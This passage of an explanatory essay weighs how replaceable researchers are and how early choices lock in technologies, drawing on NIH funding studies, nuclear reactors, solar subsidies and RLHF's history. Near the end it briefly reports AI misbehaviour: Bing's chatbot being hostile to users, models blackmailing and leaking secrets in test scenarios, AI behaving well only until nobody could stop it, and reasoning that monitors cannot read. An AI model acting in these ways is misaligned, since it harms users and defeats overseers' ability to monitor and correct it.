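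*Replaceability concerns and possible responses* cites a survey in which leaders of about twenty-five organizations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, answered a version of that question. They estimated how much money they would need today to make up for a typical recent hire being unable to work, for them or for anyone else, for three years. They named very large sums, which suggests that they didn't think the next candidate was nearly as good. But the leaders didn't actually have to pay these sums or turn them down. And because the hypothetical employee couldn't work anywhere, the answers may include the good that person would have done elsewhere, so they probably overstate what the hire added to that one organization.

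Who gets hired makes almost no difference when a company has hundreds of similar applicants and a manager decides what the new employee will do. It makes a large difference when few people have the necessary skills, since the employer may have to wait a year for the next suitable person. A candidate's unusual values can also make a large difference, but only if the job lets the employee make decisions. For example, two candidates might be equally good at testing models for dangerous behavior, but one would insist on a test that the other would skip. If the job includes deciding which dangers to test for, that one decision may matter more than any difference in skill.

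The same reasoning applies to harm. Someone who helps build a dangerous system may be right that another engineer would have built it just as quickly. But then they can't take much credit for the safety work they do in the same job, unless they have reason to think they are harder to replace in that work.

### What it costs to redirect a scientist

How soon someone else would have found a useful result depends on how readily researchers move to neglected problems. If they switch topics as soon as a better one appears, they fill gaps quickly, and no discoverer speeds up a result by much. The most careful measurements of this switching come from medicine.

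The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, mostly lets scientists propose their own projects. It also sets aside money, usually $2 million to $3 million at a time, for topics it chooses, such as pediatric brain tumors. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) used these targeted calls to measure how willing scientists are to change direction. Myers, an economist, scored how closely each call resembled a scientist's earlier papers, using software that gives a higher score to texts that share many rare terms. He then used scientists' choices of which calls to apply for, and the money each call offered, to estimate how much funding it took to make up for an unfamiliar topic.

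Scientists needed a lot of extra funding to change topic even slightly. It took a fourfold increase in expected funding to make up for moving to a topic one standard deviation less similar to their past work. The abstract of an early draft of Myers's paper, which appeared in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put this at an extra $1 million a year. One illustration in Myers's appendix starts with a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. If the virologist's next project also uses rhesus monkeys, one standard deviation is roughly the difference between testing a dengue vaccine and testing a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV.

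*Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) reports that scientists would want to expect about $4 million for changing their research by 30 percent, a change that was common in the data. No common NIH grant is that large. Familiarity mattered much more than money in the decision to apply. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020), a summary of the research, reports that being in the top 1 percent for similarity to a call has roughly a hundred times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

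Part of the reason is equipment, since a single instrument often costs more than $100,000. Scientists also spend years gaining specialized knowledge that is less useful on another topic, and many like what they do.

Myers then estimated the effect of the grants by comparing applicants with equally good proposals, some of whom won and others lost because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call, but both differences faded after four to five years. NIH grants often last about that long, so the scientists may have returned to their old interests once the money ran out. Myers suspected that a lasting change would take much larger sums.

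This is discouraging for a funder who hopes to move established scientists into a new field permanently, but less so for one who needs a particular result within five years, since the papers remain after the scientists move on. Myers found that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

High switching costs also increase the difference someone can make by filling a gap. If an established scientist would need millions of dollars to take up a slightly different topic, a neglected problem can stay neglected for years, even when many people could work on it. Someone who takes it up may therefore bring about an answer much sooner than it would otherwise have come.

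### When a leading scientist dies

Money is only one way to redirect research. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied what happens to a field when it loses a leader. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at an average age of 61. They used software to find papers on topics similar to each recent paper from a dead scientist's laboratory, and treated each resulting group as a subfield. The subfields were narrow, with a median of 58 papers when the scientist died.

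The study compared 3,076 of these subfields with 31,142 others whose stars were still alive. To make the comparison fair, it matched papers that came from the same journal and year, had similar numbers of authors and citations, and were written by stars of similar age. Before the deaths, the two groups were developing in parallel.

After a star died, their former collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the subfield than they otherwise would have, while everyone else published 8.6 percent more. Total output rose by about 5 percent, too little to distinguish from no change. By the fifth year, the increase among non-collaborators had fully offset the collaborators' decline and was still growing.

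The newcomers were mostly scientists from other fields, not the star's rivals. They worked on the subfield's central topics but drew on different and more recent literature, and were less likely to build on the star's papers. The number of their papers in the most-cited 1 percent rose by about 38 percent, while the number in the least-cited quarter barely changed.

Azoulay and colleagues checked whether stars had kept outsiders away by controlling grants or journals, but only three of the 452 had recently sat on an NIH funding panel and only three had been journal editors. They concluded that outsiders hadn't wanted to challenge a famous scientist, which fits the finding that more outsiders arrived when the star had been more eminent. This explanation is less certain than the main result, because the timing of a death is close to random but a scientist's eminence isn't.

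So these scientists were replaceable in the number of papers but not in their content, because the people who soon made up the number wrote different papers and would otherwise have stayed away. For someone trying to steer a field, a leader's contribution is the work of the leader and their followers, minus the work that outsiders would have done if the leader had not been there. This contribution could be negative even if all the leader's own work is good.

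The result also gives some reason to be less pessimistic than Myers. Individuals who received a grant changed what they did for a few years and then drifted back, but after a field lost a leader, the change in who worked on the subject was still growing years later. If the same holds elsewhere, a funder who wants lasting change might do better to help new people enter a field than to pay established ones to switch.

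### From medicine to AI

AI researchers also find it hard to leave what has worked for them. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao and Li, 2025) followed 5,359 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in the decade before the deep learning boom. The boom began in 2012, when the neural network AlexNet did far better than earlier programs at recognizing images. Researchers who had succeeded with older statistical methods, or who belonged to established teams, adapted more slowly, and their papers lost influence. Those who moved toward the new methods while keeping some connection to their old expertise did best.

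A method that plainly worked changed which papers conferences accepted, and many of these researchers moved to it without a funder having to pay them millions of dollars each. A safety technique that also makes models work better might spread the same way, with little push from anyone. But then somebody else would probably have spread it before long anyway.

Grants influence researchers less in AI than in medicine. Biomedical scientists at American universities depend heavily on the NIH, whereas an AI researcher can go to a company that offers far more pay and computing power than any grant. The $25,000 project on models' written reasoning that Manifund listed is less than a hundredth of the $4 million in Myers's estimate. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since an AI researcher can rent computers instead of buying laboratory instruments, and can often use the same skills and code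 on a new question. A grant of that size may be enough for a student who hasn't yet specialized, but it is unlikely to draw a senior researcher away from a company.

Another difference between companies and universities may help someone trying to steer AI development. Most university scientists choose their own topics, so a funder has to persuade them one at a time. An AI company can assign fifty engineers to a problem next week without quadrupling their funding. An outsider who convinces the right manager can therefore redirect many people at once, though the next manager can redirect them again just as easily.

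The study of star scientists is a weaker guide to AI companies. Azoulay and colleagues warned against applying it to fields with very small teams, such as pure mathematics, or fields that need enormous equipment, such as particle physics. Building the most capable AI models is more like particle physics. If a leading researcher leaves one of these companies, outsiders with fresh ideas can't enter the way they entered the biologists' subfields, because they don't have the computing power. The study is a better guide to small areas of safety research, where a few people set the direction and a newcomer needs only modest resources.

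### Small fields and crowded ones

In the example of the ten teams, each added team saved less time than the one before. Such *diminishing returns* are common in research because people tend to take the easiest and most promising problems first, and people in a large group are more likely to duplicate each other's work.

A simple rule of thumb is that each doubling of a field's workforce adds the same amount of progress, so one more person adds an amount inversely proportional to the number already there. AI safety had about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025. By this rule, an extra worker adds a hundred times as much there as in an equally important field of 110,000, and a newcomer in 2022, when AI safety had about 400 workers, added nearly three times as much as a newcomer in 2025.

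The evidence for diminishing returns is mostly indirect. In *Science is getting harder*, Clancy counted how often Nobel prizes went to recent work. Before the 1970s, about 90 percent of awards were for papers from the previous twenty years. By 2015, the ten-year average was closer to 50 percent, even though the world had many more scientists. The best discoveries in these old fields may be becoming rarer, but a growing backlog of deserving older work could produce the same pattern. Neither explanation quantifies how quickly returns fall.

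The rule breaks down in very small fields. A person working alone on a topic has nobody to share tools with, learn from or ask to check their proofs, so the second and third people may add more than the first. A field can also be small because capable people tried it and made no progress, in which case no easy problems are left. The size of a field is also a poor guide to how many people work on a particular question within it. In AI safety, twenty groups may be working on one popular problem while nobody works on an equally important one.

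Replaceability also depends on how large the field will be. If new donations make AI safety ten times larger in three years, newcomers will soon do much of what today's researchers are doing. Today's work will then keep its value only if someone needs it sooner or the newcomers build on it. Growth replaces less of the work that few newcomers care about. Baumann mainly wants to prevent advanced AI from causing suffering on an enormous scale, and expected fewer people to work on that than on making AI follow human values.

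## How small early choices become hard to reverse

Making a discovery two years sooner matters most when someone makes a lasting decision in those two years. Engineers can usually return to an earlier design idea, but once people have built on the chosen design, going back can become too expensive, even if the original choice seemed minor. Economists call this *path dependence*, meaning that early events, even small ones, affect the final outcome.

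A common cause is *increasing returns*, where a technology becomes more attractive as more people use it. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers don't care which side of the road they use. They use both sides at first, until one gets ahead, perhaps because a dog ran into the road at the wrong moment. Everyone then has a strong reason to join the majority. Nobody could have predicted the winning side from the drivers' preferences, and bribing a few drivers to switch later would achieve nothing. Arthur developed the paper into a 1989 article, which has more than 13,000 citations according to Page's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*.

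Returns can increase because engineers learn from use, as they did after the first supersonic aircraft flew. They can also increase because users need to be compatible with one another. *Path Dependence*, an article in the EH.net encyclopedia of economic history, gives the example of railways, which benefit more from a track gauge when more of the lines they connect to use it. For some technologies, returns fall instead. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as it spreads, because people dam the best rivers first.

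### Drawing balls from an urn

A simple model shows why timing matters. An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball without looking, returns it, adds another of the same color, and repeats this thousands of times. *Historical Small Events and the Eclipse of Utopia* (Yalcintas, 2006) uses this process to illustrate how a small event reinforces itself, since each red draw makes another red draw more likely. The proportion of red eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 percent, so red has a 50 percent chance of a long-run majority.

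Suppose someone adds two red balls before the first draw. Red's chance of a majority rises to 87.5 percent. If the urn had started with fifty balls of each color, the same two balls would have raised that chance to only about 58 percent.

| Red balls at the start | Blue balls at the start | Chance that red ends up with a majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 87.5% |
| 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 50 | 50 | 50% |
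| 52 | 50 | about 58% |
| 62 | 50 | about 87% |

In the fuller urn, it takes about twelve extra red balls to have the effect that two had in the nearly empty one. This is the best argument for acting early. But early influence is just as easy for an opponent, who can cancel the whole effect by adding two blue balls to the nearly empty urn. Luck can also undo much of it. If the first draw after adding the two reds is blue, red's chance drops from 87.5 to about 69 percent.

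The model also makes strong assumptions: neither color is better than the other, no ball ever leaves the urn, nobody introduces a third color, and the chance of drawing a color exactly matches its share. If customers preferred the blue technology on its merits, their chance of choosing it would be higher than its share, and it could overcome a poor start. A person who wants to help also has to know, while the urn is nearly empty, that this urn will matter and that red is the color to add.

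### When a lead becomes permanent

In the urn, red's share may settle at 55 percent. Arthur showed how one technology can instead take the whole market. In his model, people replace their machines one at a time, in random order, and each chooses technology A or B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology improves as more people adopt it.

Suppose people are choosing between two technologies, A and B. At first, each person gets 10 units of value from the one they prefer and 8 from the other. Each adoption adds 0.1 units to a technology's value. While the two have similar numbers of adoptions, everybody picks their favorite, and the lead goes up and down like a running count of coin tosses. Once A is 21 adoptions ahead, its extra 2.1 units outweigh the 2-unit advantage that B's supporters see in B, so everybody chooses A from then on and its lead keeps growing.

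With these numbers, one technology wins after 441 choices on average. Starting A with two free adoptions raises its chance of winning from 50 to about 55 percent, a much smaller effect than adding two balls to the nearly empty urn. But after A wins, reversing the result gets steadily more expensive. By the time A is 121 adoptions ahead, B's own supporters would each need a subsidy of more than 10 units to choose B, which is more than B was worth to them at the start. If each adoption made a technology *less* valuable, a lead would push people toward the rival, and the effects of early accidents would fade.

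Arthur simplified the problem by assuming that people can't wait and that nobody owns either technology. AI companies do own theirs, and can sell early access at a loss to gain users. Anyone who hopes to win cheaply by acting early may therefore be competing with companies that have the same idea and much more money.

### From submarines to power stations

The light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water to cool its fuel and slow its neutrons, became the dominant nuclear design partly because of an early lead. Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's reactor program, needed a reactor compact enough for a submarine and chose a design that keeps the water under high pressure. The submarine *Nautilus* first sailed under nuclear power in January 1955.

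By then the US government also wanted a civilian power plant quickly, because it was competing with the Soviet Union. According to Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?*, the quickest way was for Rickover's team to adapt a reactor designed for an aircraft carrier. The plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, was running less than four years after construction began. Milton Shaw, who led the team, took charge of the government's reactor development in 1964, while private companies were extending the Navy's design.

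In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors looked likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*. Britain had opened a gas-cooled station at Calder Hall in 1956. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argues that light water came to dominate largely because the US Navy adopted it early and developed it heavily, even though people considered it inferior to other designs. When utilities began to buy reactors, light water had a large head start. By the time its rivals were ready, engineers had more experience with it and companies had invested in it.

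The Navy's choice was early but large. Shippingport alone cost about $72.5 million (more than $800 million in today's money) and drew on a naval program that taxpayers had already financed. In the 1960s, General Electric and Westinghouse helped the design spread further by selling about a dozen light-water plants at fixed prices, and they lost hundreds of millions of dollars on them.

Light water did not win everywhere, either. Canada kept building heavy-water reactors, and Britain kept building gas-cooled ones for decades. It is also hard to know how well the losing designs would have performed with as much development, so the evidence that the Navy's choice lasted is stronger than the evidence that the world ended up with a worse reactor.

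The case is imperfect evidence about steering because Rickover was trying to power submarines, and his effect on civilian nuclear power was mostly a by-product. He could also order the reactor he wanted, which an outside researcher trying to influence an AI company cannot do.

### The price of cheap solar power

Solar power, Drago's example of a deliberate substitute, shows how much such steering can cost. In the 1950s, solar cells were so expensive that satellites were one of their few sensible uses. Japan began subsidizing rooftop panels on a large scale in 1994. In 2000, Germany guaranteed the owners of new panels about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for twenty years, more than three times what households then paid for electricity.

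The guaranteed price created a market, and manufacturers built larger factories to serve it, first in Japan and Germany and later mostly in China. Over several decades, the price of solar modules fell by roughly 20 percent each time the total number ever produced doubled. At that rate, ten doublings reduce the price by about 89 percent. Module prices fell by more than 90 percent between 2000 and 2020.

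The relationship between price and production doesn't prove that the subsidies caused the whole decline, because falling prices also increase sales. Chinese state support and better silicon manufacturing also contributed to the decline. Still, very few people would have put panels on German roofs at full price in 2000. Public support probably brought cheap solar power forward by years, though we can't say how many.

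German electricity customers are paying well over €100 billion for this support, more than fifty times what the thirteen AI safety funders listed by Manifund expect to give in 2026. The support is so expensive partly because solar power was competing with coal and gas plants that engineers had been improving for a century. In the urn comparison, the Germans were adding red balls to an urn that already held a great many blue ones.

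### When temporary support is enough

*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models when a government can stop paying to support a clean technology such as solar power. In the model, an economy uses a clean and a dirty technology, and each scientist chooses which one to improve according to expected profit. The more advanced technology is more rewarding to work on because improvements build on earlier ones in the same technology, and because it has the larger market. The less advanced technology has one advantage: its output is scarcer and sells for more.

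How these incentives balance depends on whether one technology can replace the other. If customers readily switch between them, scarcity doesn't raise the price much, and scientists move to the technology that is already ahead, which in the model is the dirty one. A large enough subsidy moves them all to clean research. The clean technology then improves while the dirty one doesn't, and once the clean technology has caught up, scientists keep working on it without a subsidy.

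This is an encouraging result, but "temporary" can mean a very long time. The table puts illustrative numbers into the model. It assumes that whichever technology scientists work on improves by 2 percent a year, and that a 1 percent change in the relative price of the two makes buyers change the proportions they use by 3 percent. (Machines account for a third of the value of production.)

| How much better the dirty technology is at the start | Years of subsidy until the clean one catches up | Years after the switch to achieve what would have been one year's growth |
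|---|---|---|
| 2 times | about 35 | 3 |
| 4 times | about 70 | 6 |
| 10 times | about 116 | 18 |

Delay makes it harder to switch designs because scientists spend the extra years widening the gap. A design can catch up sooner in a field that moves quickly. If its performance doubled every year once researchers took it up, it could close a twofold gap in one year, but waiting another year to take it up would also double the gap.

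The result weakens as the two technologies become worse substitutes. Under the same assumptions about machines, if a 1 percent change in relative price changes the proportions by only 1.2 percent, a temporary subsidy still shifts research permanently, but dirty production keeps growing by about 0.4 percent a year. This happens because better clean machines make the economy richer, and a richer economy also uses more of the dirty input. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the government would then have to intervene permanently.

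When the technologies are complements, so that each is of little use without the other, a temporary subsidy has no long-run effect on what scientists work on. They already have a reason to work on whichever technology lags behind. Once it has caught up, they divide their time between the two in the same proportions as they would have without the subsidy.

There is some evidence that inventors respond to prices in this way. New air conditioners mainly got cheaper while energy prices were stable, but became more energy efficient after oil prices rose. However, the scientists in the model change subject freely, unlike the ones Myers studied. Based on the model, Myers's grant winners may have drifted back because the money ran out before the new subject could attract people by itself.

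In the model, the government can redirect every scientist at once, but a philanthropist funding AI work can redirect only a few, while everyone else keeps improving the competing design. Two ways of building a coding assistant, one of which is easier to monitor, may be close enough substitutes for a temporary push to have a lasting effect. But the funder still has to make the safer one good enough for companies to take over its development. A tool for monitoring powerful AI models is more like a complement to them, since better models make it more useful. Companies may eventually pay for such tools anyway, provided their customers or regulators care about what the tools catch.

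### A weak example and a strong argument

Economists long used the QWERTY keyboard to illustrate lock-in. In Yalcintas's retelling, the metal parts of early typewriters jammed, so the designers arranged the letters to slow typists down. Electronic keyboards don't jam, but people still use the layout, supposedly because everyone has learned it. August Dvorak's rival layout from the 1930s never caught on, even though it did well in a US Navy test in 1944.

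In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) reexamined the records of typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse. According to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*, Dvorak apparently helped oversee the Navy's test, and a later study for the US government's General Services Administration failed to confirm its results. Some ergonomic studies did find Dvorak's layout faster, by 2.3 to 6.2 percent.

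That gain is small compared with the effort of learning to type again. Suppose retraining takes 100 hours. Someone who types for two hours every working day and becomes 5 percent faster saves less than six minutes a day, and needs about four years to recover that time. People may be keeping QWERTY because switching isn't worth it, in which case the market outcome isn't much of a mistake.

Liebowitz and Margolis seriously weaken the claim that markets often get stuck with much worse technologies. They do less to weaken the case for steering, which doesn't depend on users getting stuck with a worse one. If two designs are about equally good for their users, early events can decide which one is adopted, and competitors have little reason to reverse the result. The person who chooses a keyboard layout also has to type on it, whereas an AI company might choose the design that is best for its customers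 even though the other would be safer for everybody else.

The broader case for path dependence doesn't depend on keyboards. Clancy, in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, borrows a thought experiment from the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who expected that if the history of life were rewound and run again, the results would be radically different. For technology, Clancy argues that the number of possible inventions is enormous because inventors make new things by combining old ones. Arthur illustrates the scale with the typewriter, whose forty or so keys allow more than 10<sup>47</sup> layouts. Inventors explore these possibilities haphazardly and miss most of them. Some of the few they find get an early lead by accident and then attract most of the later effort.

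Clancy thinks this reasoning, taken alone, goes too far. Perhaps only a few of the possible combinations are useful, in which case inventors will tend to find the same ones. Many different lines of research can lead to the same law of nature. People, unlike evolution, can also look ahead and rule out bad ideas without building them. Clancy concludes that path dependence is probably strong but limited, in that policy can have a big effect on the timing, order and details of technologies, but the major paradigms will tend to appear eventually.

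This seems about right, and it fits the reactor case well. Once physicists understood fission, somebody was very likely to build nuclear power stations, but it was much less certain which liquid or gas would cool them.

### Increasing returns in AI

An accident of this kind helped make modern AI possible. Most of the important ideas behind *deep learning*, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, date from the 1980s or earlier, but they weren't practical until computing power became cheap. That power came from graphics chips, which companies made for video games and which happen to be good at doing many simple calculations at once. AlexNet, the network that set off the deep learning boom, ran on two of these chips.

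In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the term *hardware lottery* to describe how an idea can win because it suits existing hardware and software, even if another idea would have been better with different machines. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) describes how deep learning's success attracted investment in more data and computers suited to it, which made it still more attractive.

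Klinger and colleagues tried to measure whether AI research had become narrower. They used software to sort papers from a large preprint archive into topics and calculated how diverse the mix was each year. Diversity had stagnated after a period of growth in the field. Papers involving private companies covered a narrower range of topics than university papers but had more influence. Company researchers concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power, and did relatively little work on other methods, on health, or on the ethical and social implications of AI.

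Individual researchers have little reason to prevent this. Someone who keeps working on an unpopular approach helps the whole field if the popular one fails, but gets little of the benefit and is probably better off joining the majority. Klinger and colleagues worry that people will discover the dominant approach's drawbacks only after it has become hard to abandon.

The study's measurements are consistent with lock-in but don't establish it, because diversity would also stop growing if researchers had tried many methods and found one that works best. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to know how well the neglected methods would perform with comparable funding and with hardware made for them, and nobody has run that experiment. The study also predates ChatGPT, so it can't show how the enormous investment since then has affected the range of research.

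Choices that become more useful as more people adopt them may be easier to influence in the tools and standards that surround AI models. In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting AI models to other software. OpenAI and Google announced support for it within six months. Each program that adopts the format makes it more useful to developers of other programs. The first version did not define a standard way to check who was connecting, but a revision in March 2025 added one. The protocol's developers could fix this quickly because the format was only a few months old. If they had waited until millions of programs relied on the original version, many owners would have had little reason to update.

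Companies are also starting to build up material that AI agents need to write software. In *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, Schieferdecker (2026) argues that this creates new path dependencies, because whoever controls the technical conditions for producing software gains strategic power. She describes a kind of development in which agents continuously write and rewrite code, while the specification of what the software should do remains as a reference for checking their work. If she is right, code may become easier to replace, since an agent can rewrite it, while specifications, tests and written policies would be harder to change. A safety rule or a careless permission written into them early might then outlast many generations of code.

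### The bitter lesson

The strongest reason to doubt that early choices in AI matter much is the field's own history. *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, argues that general methods that can use more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Chess programmers spent years trying to encode what good players know, but their programs lost to ones that searched huge numbers of moves. Something similar happened in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Building in human expertise helped at first and satisfied the researchers, but it later held progress back.

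The history of deep learning supports Sutton's argument and weakens the case for lock-in. Neural networks were unfashionable for long periods, with little funding and the wrong hardware, but they became dominant anyway. Joshua Tenenbaum, an AI researcher whom Klinger and colleagues quote, takes hope from this for his own approach, though he admits that it might take "another couple decades". Losing the hardware lottery delayed neural networks but didn't eliminate them. But a twenty-year delay is as bad as a permanent defeat for someone who cares about which AI systems exist during the next ten years.

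Hooker's point also complicates Sutton's. A method can only use the computing power that people have built, and companies now design chips around the calculations that today's neural networks need. A rival method that would scale just as well on other chips will look worse on these. The bitter lesson may therefore partly reflect which methods suited the available machines, although the pattern Sutton describes held for decades while the machines changed a great deal.

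Even taken at face value, Sutton's lesson leaves many designs open, because several may use extra computing power equally well. It is mainly a reason to avoid safety methods that require people to write down good behavior by hand, since these will probably fall behind as models improve. Readable reasoning is in a better position because a model can use more computing power by writing out more steps, which has given developers a commercial reason to adopt the practice. But if models turn out to reason more efficiently in strings of numbers that nobody can read, the lesson will count against readable text, and developers may abandon it despite the monitoring tools they have built around it.

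## Influence through research agendas

Even a safety method that improves with more computing power has to get from a paper into a product. Someone shows that the idea works, usually on a small system. An engineer at an AI company then finds it useful, the company makes it a standard part of training or testing, and competitors copy it.

Companies usually don't adopt the ideas that a research agenda produces, often because the ideas have drawbacks. For example, changes to an image that are too small for people to notice can make a neural network misidentify it. In 2017, Aleksander Madry and colleagues showed that training on such altered images makes a network much harder to fool. But the training also reduced accuracy on ordinary images from about 95 to 87 percent in a standard collection of small photographs. A company whose customers mostly send ordinary images has little reason to accept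 that loss. Other ideas need a different kind of system from the one companies are building. A theorem about programs with explicitly written goals, for example, is hard to apply to a network whose behavior comes from billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand.

### Learning from human feedback

The safety idea that has spread furthest is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system tries things and receives a numerical reward, so somebody has to write a formula for the reward. That is easy for a video game with a score and hard for "do a good backflip". In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed a way around this. A person watches two short clips of the system's behavior and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each clip a score that predicts these choices:

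chance that a person prefers clip A = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*a* − *b*)</sup>)

Here *a* and *b* are the scores of the two clips. If they are 3 and 1, the model predicts an 88 percent chance that the person will choose A. If the person chooses B, training moves the scores closer together. The system then learns from the reward model's scores instead of a handwritten formula. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour.

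In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) explains why someone worried about dangerous AI would work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He thought the simplest plausible way to make AI do what people want was to train it on people's judgments of its actions. He expected this method to run into problems, because people can't always tell whether an action is good, and a system might behave well only until nobody could stop it. He wanted researchers to work on those problems, but most weren't interested because they thought human judgments were too expensive to train on at all.

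OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The training initially lowered the model's scores on some reading and translation tests, but the researchers largely fixed this by mixing in some of the original training on ordinary text. The method then made the product much better with few drawbacks. OpenAI used it for ChatGPT, and Anthropic, Google and Meta used it for their own assistants.

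### Whether it hastened the race

ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch, and Google and Microsoft rushed to compete. If RLHF made ChatGPT's success possible, safety researchers may have helped start the race that many of them feared.

In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success. Christiano found the figure absurdly high until the critic explained that it was 2 to 5 percent of the $200 billion to $500 billion in total AI investment. He could accept that, but thought it would bring human-level AI only a week or two closer. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed such AI by one to four weeks, while the critic estimated eight to sixteen, partly because much of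 the new money would go directly toward general AI. The critic worried even more that additional companies had joined the race, which would make regulation harder.

How much of this to blame on RLHF depends on what OpenAI would have done without it. The obvious alternative was supervised training, in which a model imitates good example conversations. Christiano thought this would have had a very similar effect, and credited ChatGPT's success to its convenient interface and to a public that hadn't noticed how good language models had become. The critic pointed to a single product, which isn't enough to settle the question. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, had apparently been trained without RLHF and became notorious in early 2023 for being hostile to users. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had just trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models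 without RLHF did not.

Whichever side is right, the benefit and the harm of RLHF were probably either both small or both large. If supervised training would have worked nearly as well, RLHF did little to improve how assistants behave or to sell ChatGPT. If assistants were unusable without RLHF, it contributed a lot to both.

Another commenter argued that the work was at best neutral, because it made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and it sped up AI if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters, and that one has to weigh harms against benefits. He had always expected somebody to develop RLHF eventually, and he thought safety researchers got a head start on the next problems by doing it before it was commercially important.

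This can be a good trade. Suppose safety researchers have a method in 2019 that companies would otherwise have developed in 2022, when their models became good enough to sell. The researchers gain three years to study its flaws, while the products arrive only slightly sooner. But Christiano admits the head start was less useful than he had hoped. He had planned to move on to methods such as *debate*, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. These methods needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected, so researchers could have worked on other things until someone else developed RLHF. He considers this the strongest argument that the work had little impact.

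Christiano's "wild" guess is that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent while he was at OpenAI, and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He is judging his own work, and his estimate doesn't cover everything that followed from ChatGPT. Still, even the critic's figure for ChatGPT is only months. RLHF clearly changed how companies train AI, but it is much less clear that the change was good overall, or that it would have come much later without safety researchers.

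### Measuring capability spillover

RLHF is the best-known case of capability spillover, safety work that also makes AI more powerful or profitable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for a general way to tell safety progress from ordinary progress. They combined 26 chat models' scores on twelve tests of abilities such as mathematics and reading into one capability score per model, giving more weight to the tests that best separated the models. They then checked whether models that ranked higher on capability also ranked higher on safety tests. The correlation can range from 100 percent, when the two rankings are identical, to −100 percent, when one is the reverse of the other.

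| What the safety test is supposed to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Calibration (whether stated confidence matches accuracy), by Brier score | 95.5% |
| Recognizing everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Calibration, by calibration error | 20.1% |
| Resisting *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards (three kinds) | −28.4% to −42.8% |
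| Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. About half of the safety tests correlated highly with capability. A company can improve its scores on those safety tests by training a larger model and then advertise the result as safety progress, a practice Ren and colleagues call *safetywashing*.

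The two rows on calibration show how this can happen. Suppose one model is right 60 percent of the time and its stated confidence is always 60 percent, so it is perfectly calibrated. Another is right 95 percent of the time, but its stated confidence is always 85 percent. The Brier score adds a penalty for misplaced confidence to a penalty for uncertainty about the answer, and lower is better. The first model gets 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 and the second gets 0.01 + 0.0475 = 0.0575. The second model scores much better despite its worse calibration because it is right far more often.

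A high correlation also suggests that a researcher's work on a topic may be replaceable. If larger models will be better at avoiding misconceptions anyway, a researcher who improves this today mostly makes the improvement happen sooner. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend working on problems that persist or get worse as models become more capable.

However, their figures show only whether capable models do better on safety tests. They don't directly measure spillover, the extent to which safety work makes models more capable. A technique might help a model avoid misconceptions without improving anything else. To measure a technique's spillover, researchers would have to train the same model with and without it and compare the two versions' abilities.

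*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the study (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), drew other objections from readers. One pointed out that newer models are more capable and have probably also had more safety training, so the correlations may reflect the history of the industry more than the tests themselves. If developers began removing knowledge about weapons from their best models, the −87.5 percent correlation could become positive without any change to the test. Someone could also lower a correlation by choosing which models to include. Adamk, who co-wrote the study, agreed that the figures don't show cause and effect and might not hold for later models, but considered them a practical first step toward finding the problems that scale won't solve.

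A newer study, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), tested up to 22 models from 2024–25 and found less consistent relationships. Models that did better on two tests of knowledge also completed more retail customer-service tasks, with a correlation of 60 percent. But they did worse at refraining from blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios (−44 percent), and were barely better at resisting jailbreaks (8 percent). When the team expanded the sample to about 40 models, these last two correlations changed to −16 and 34 percent. The changes were within the margin of error, so neither relationship is well established.

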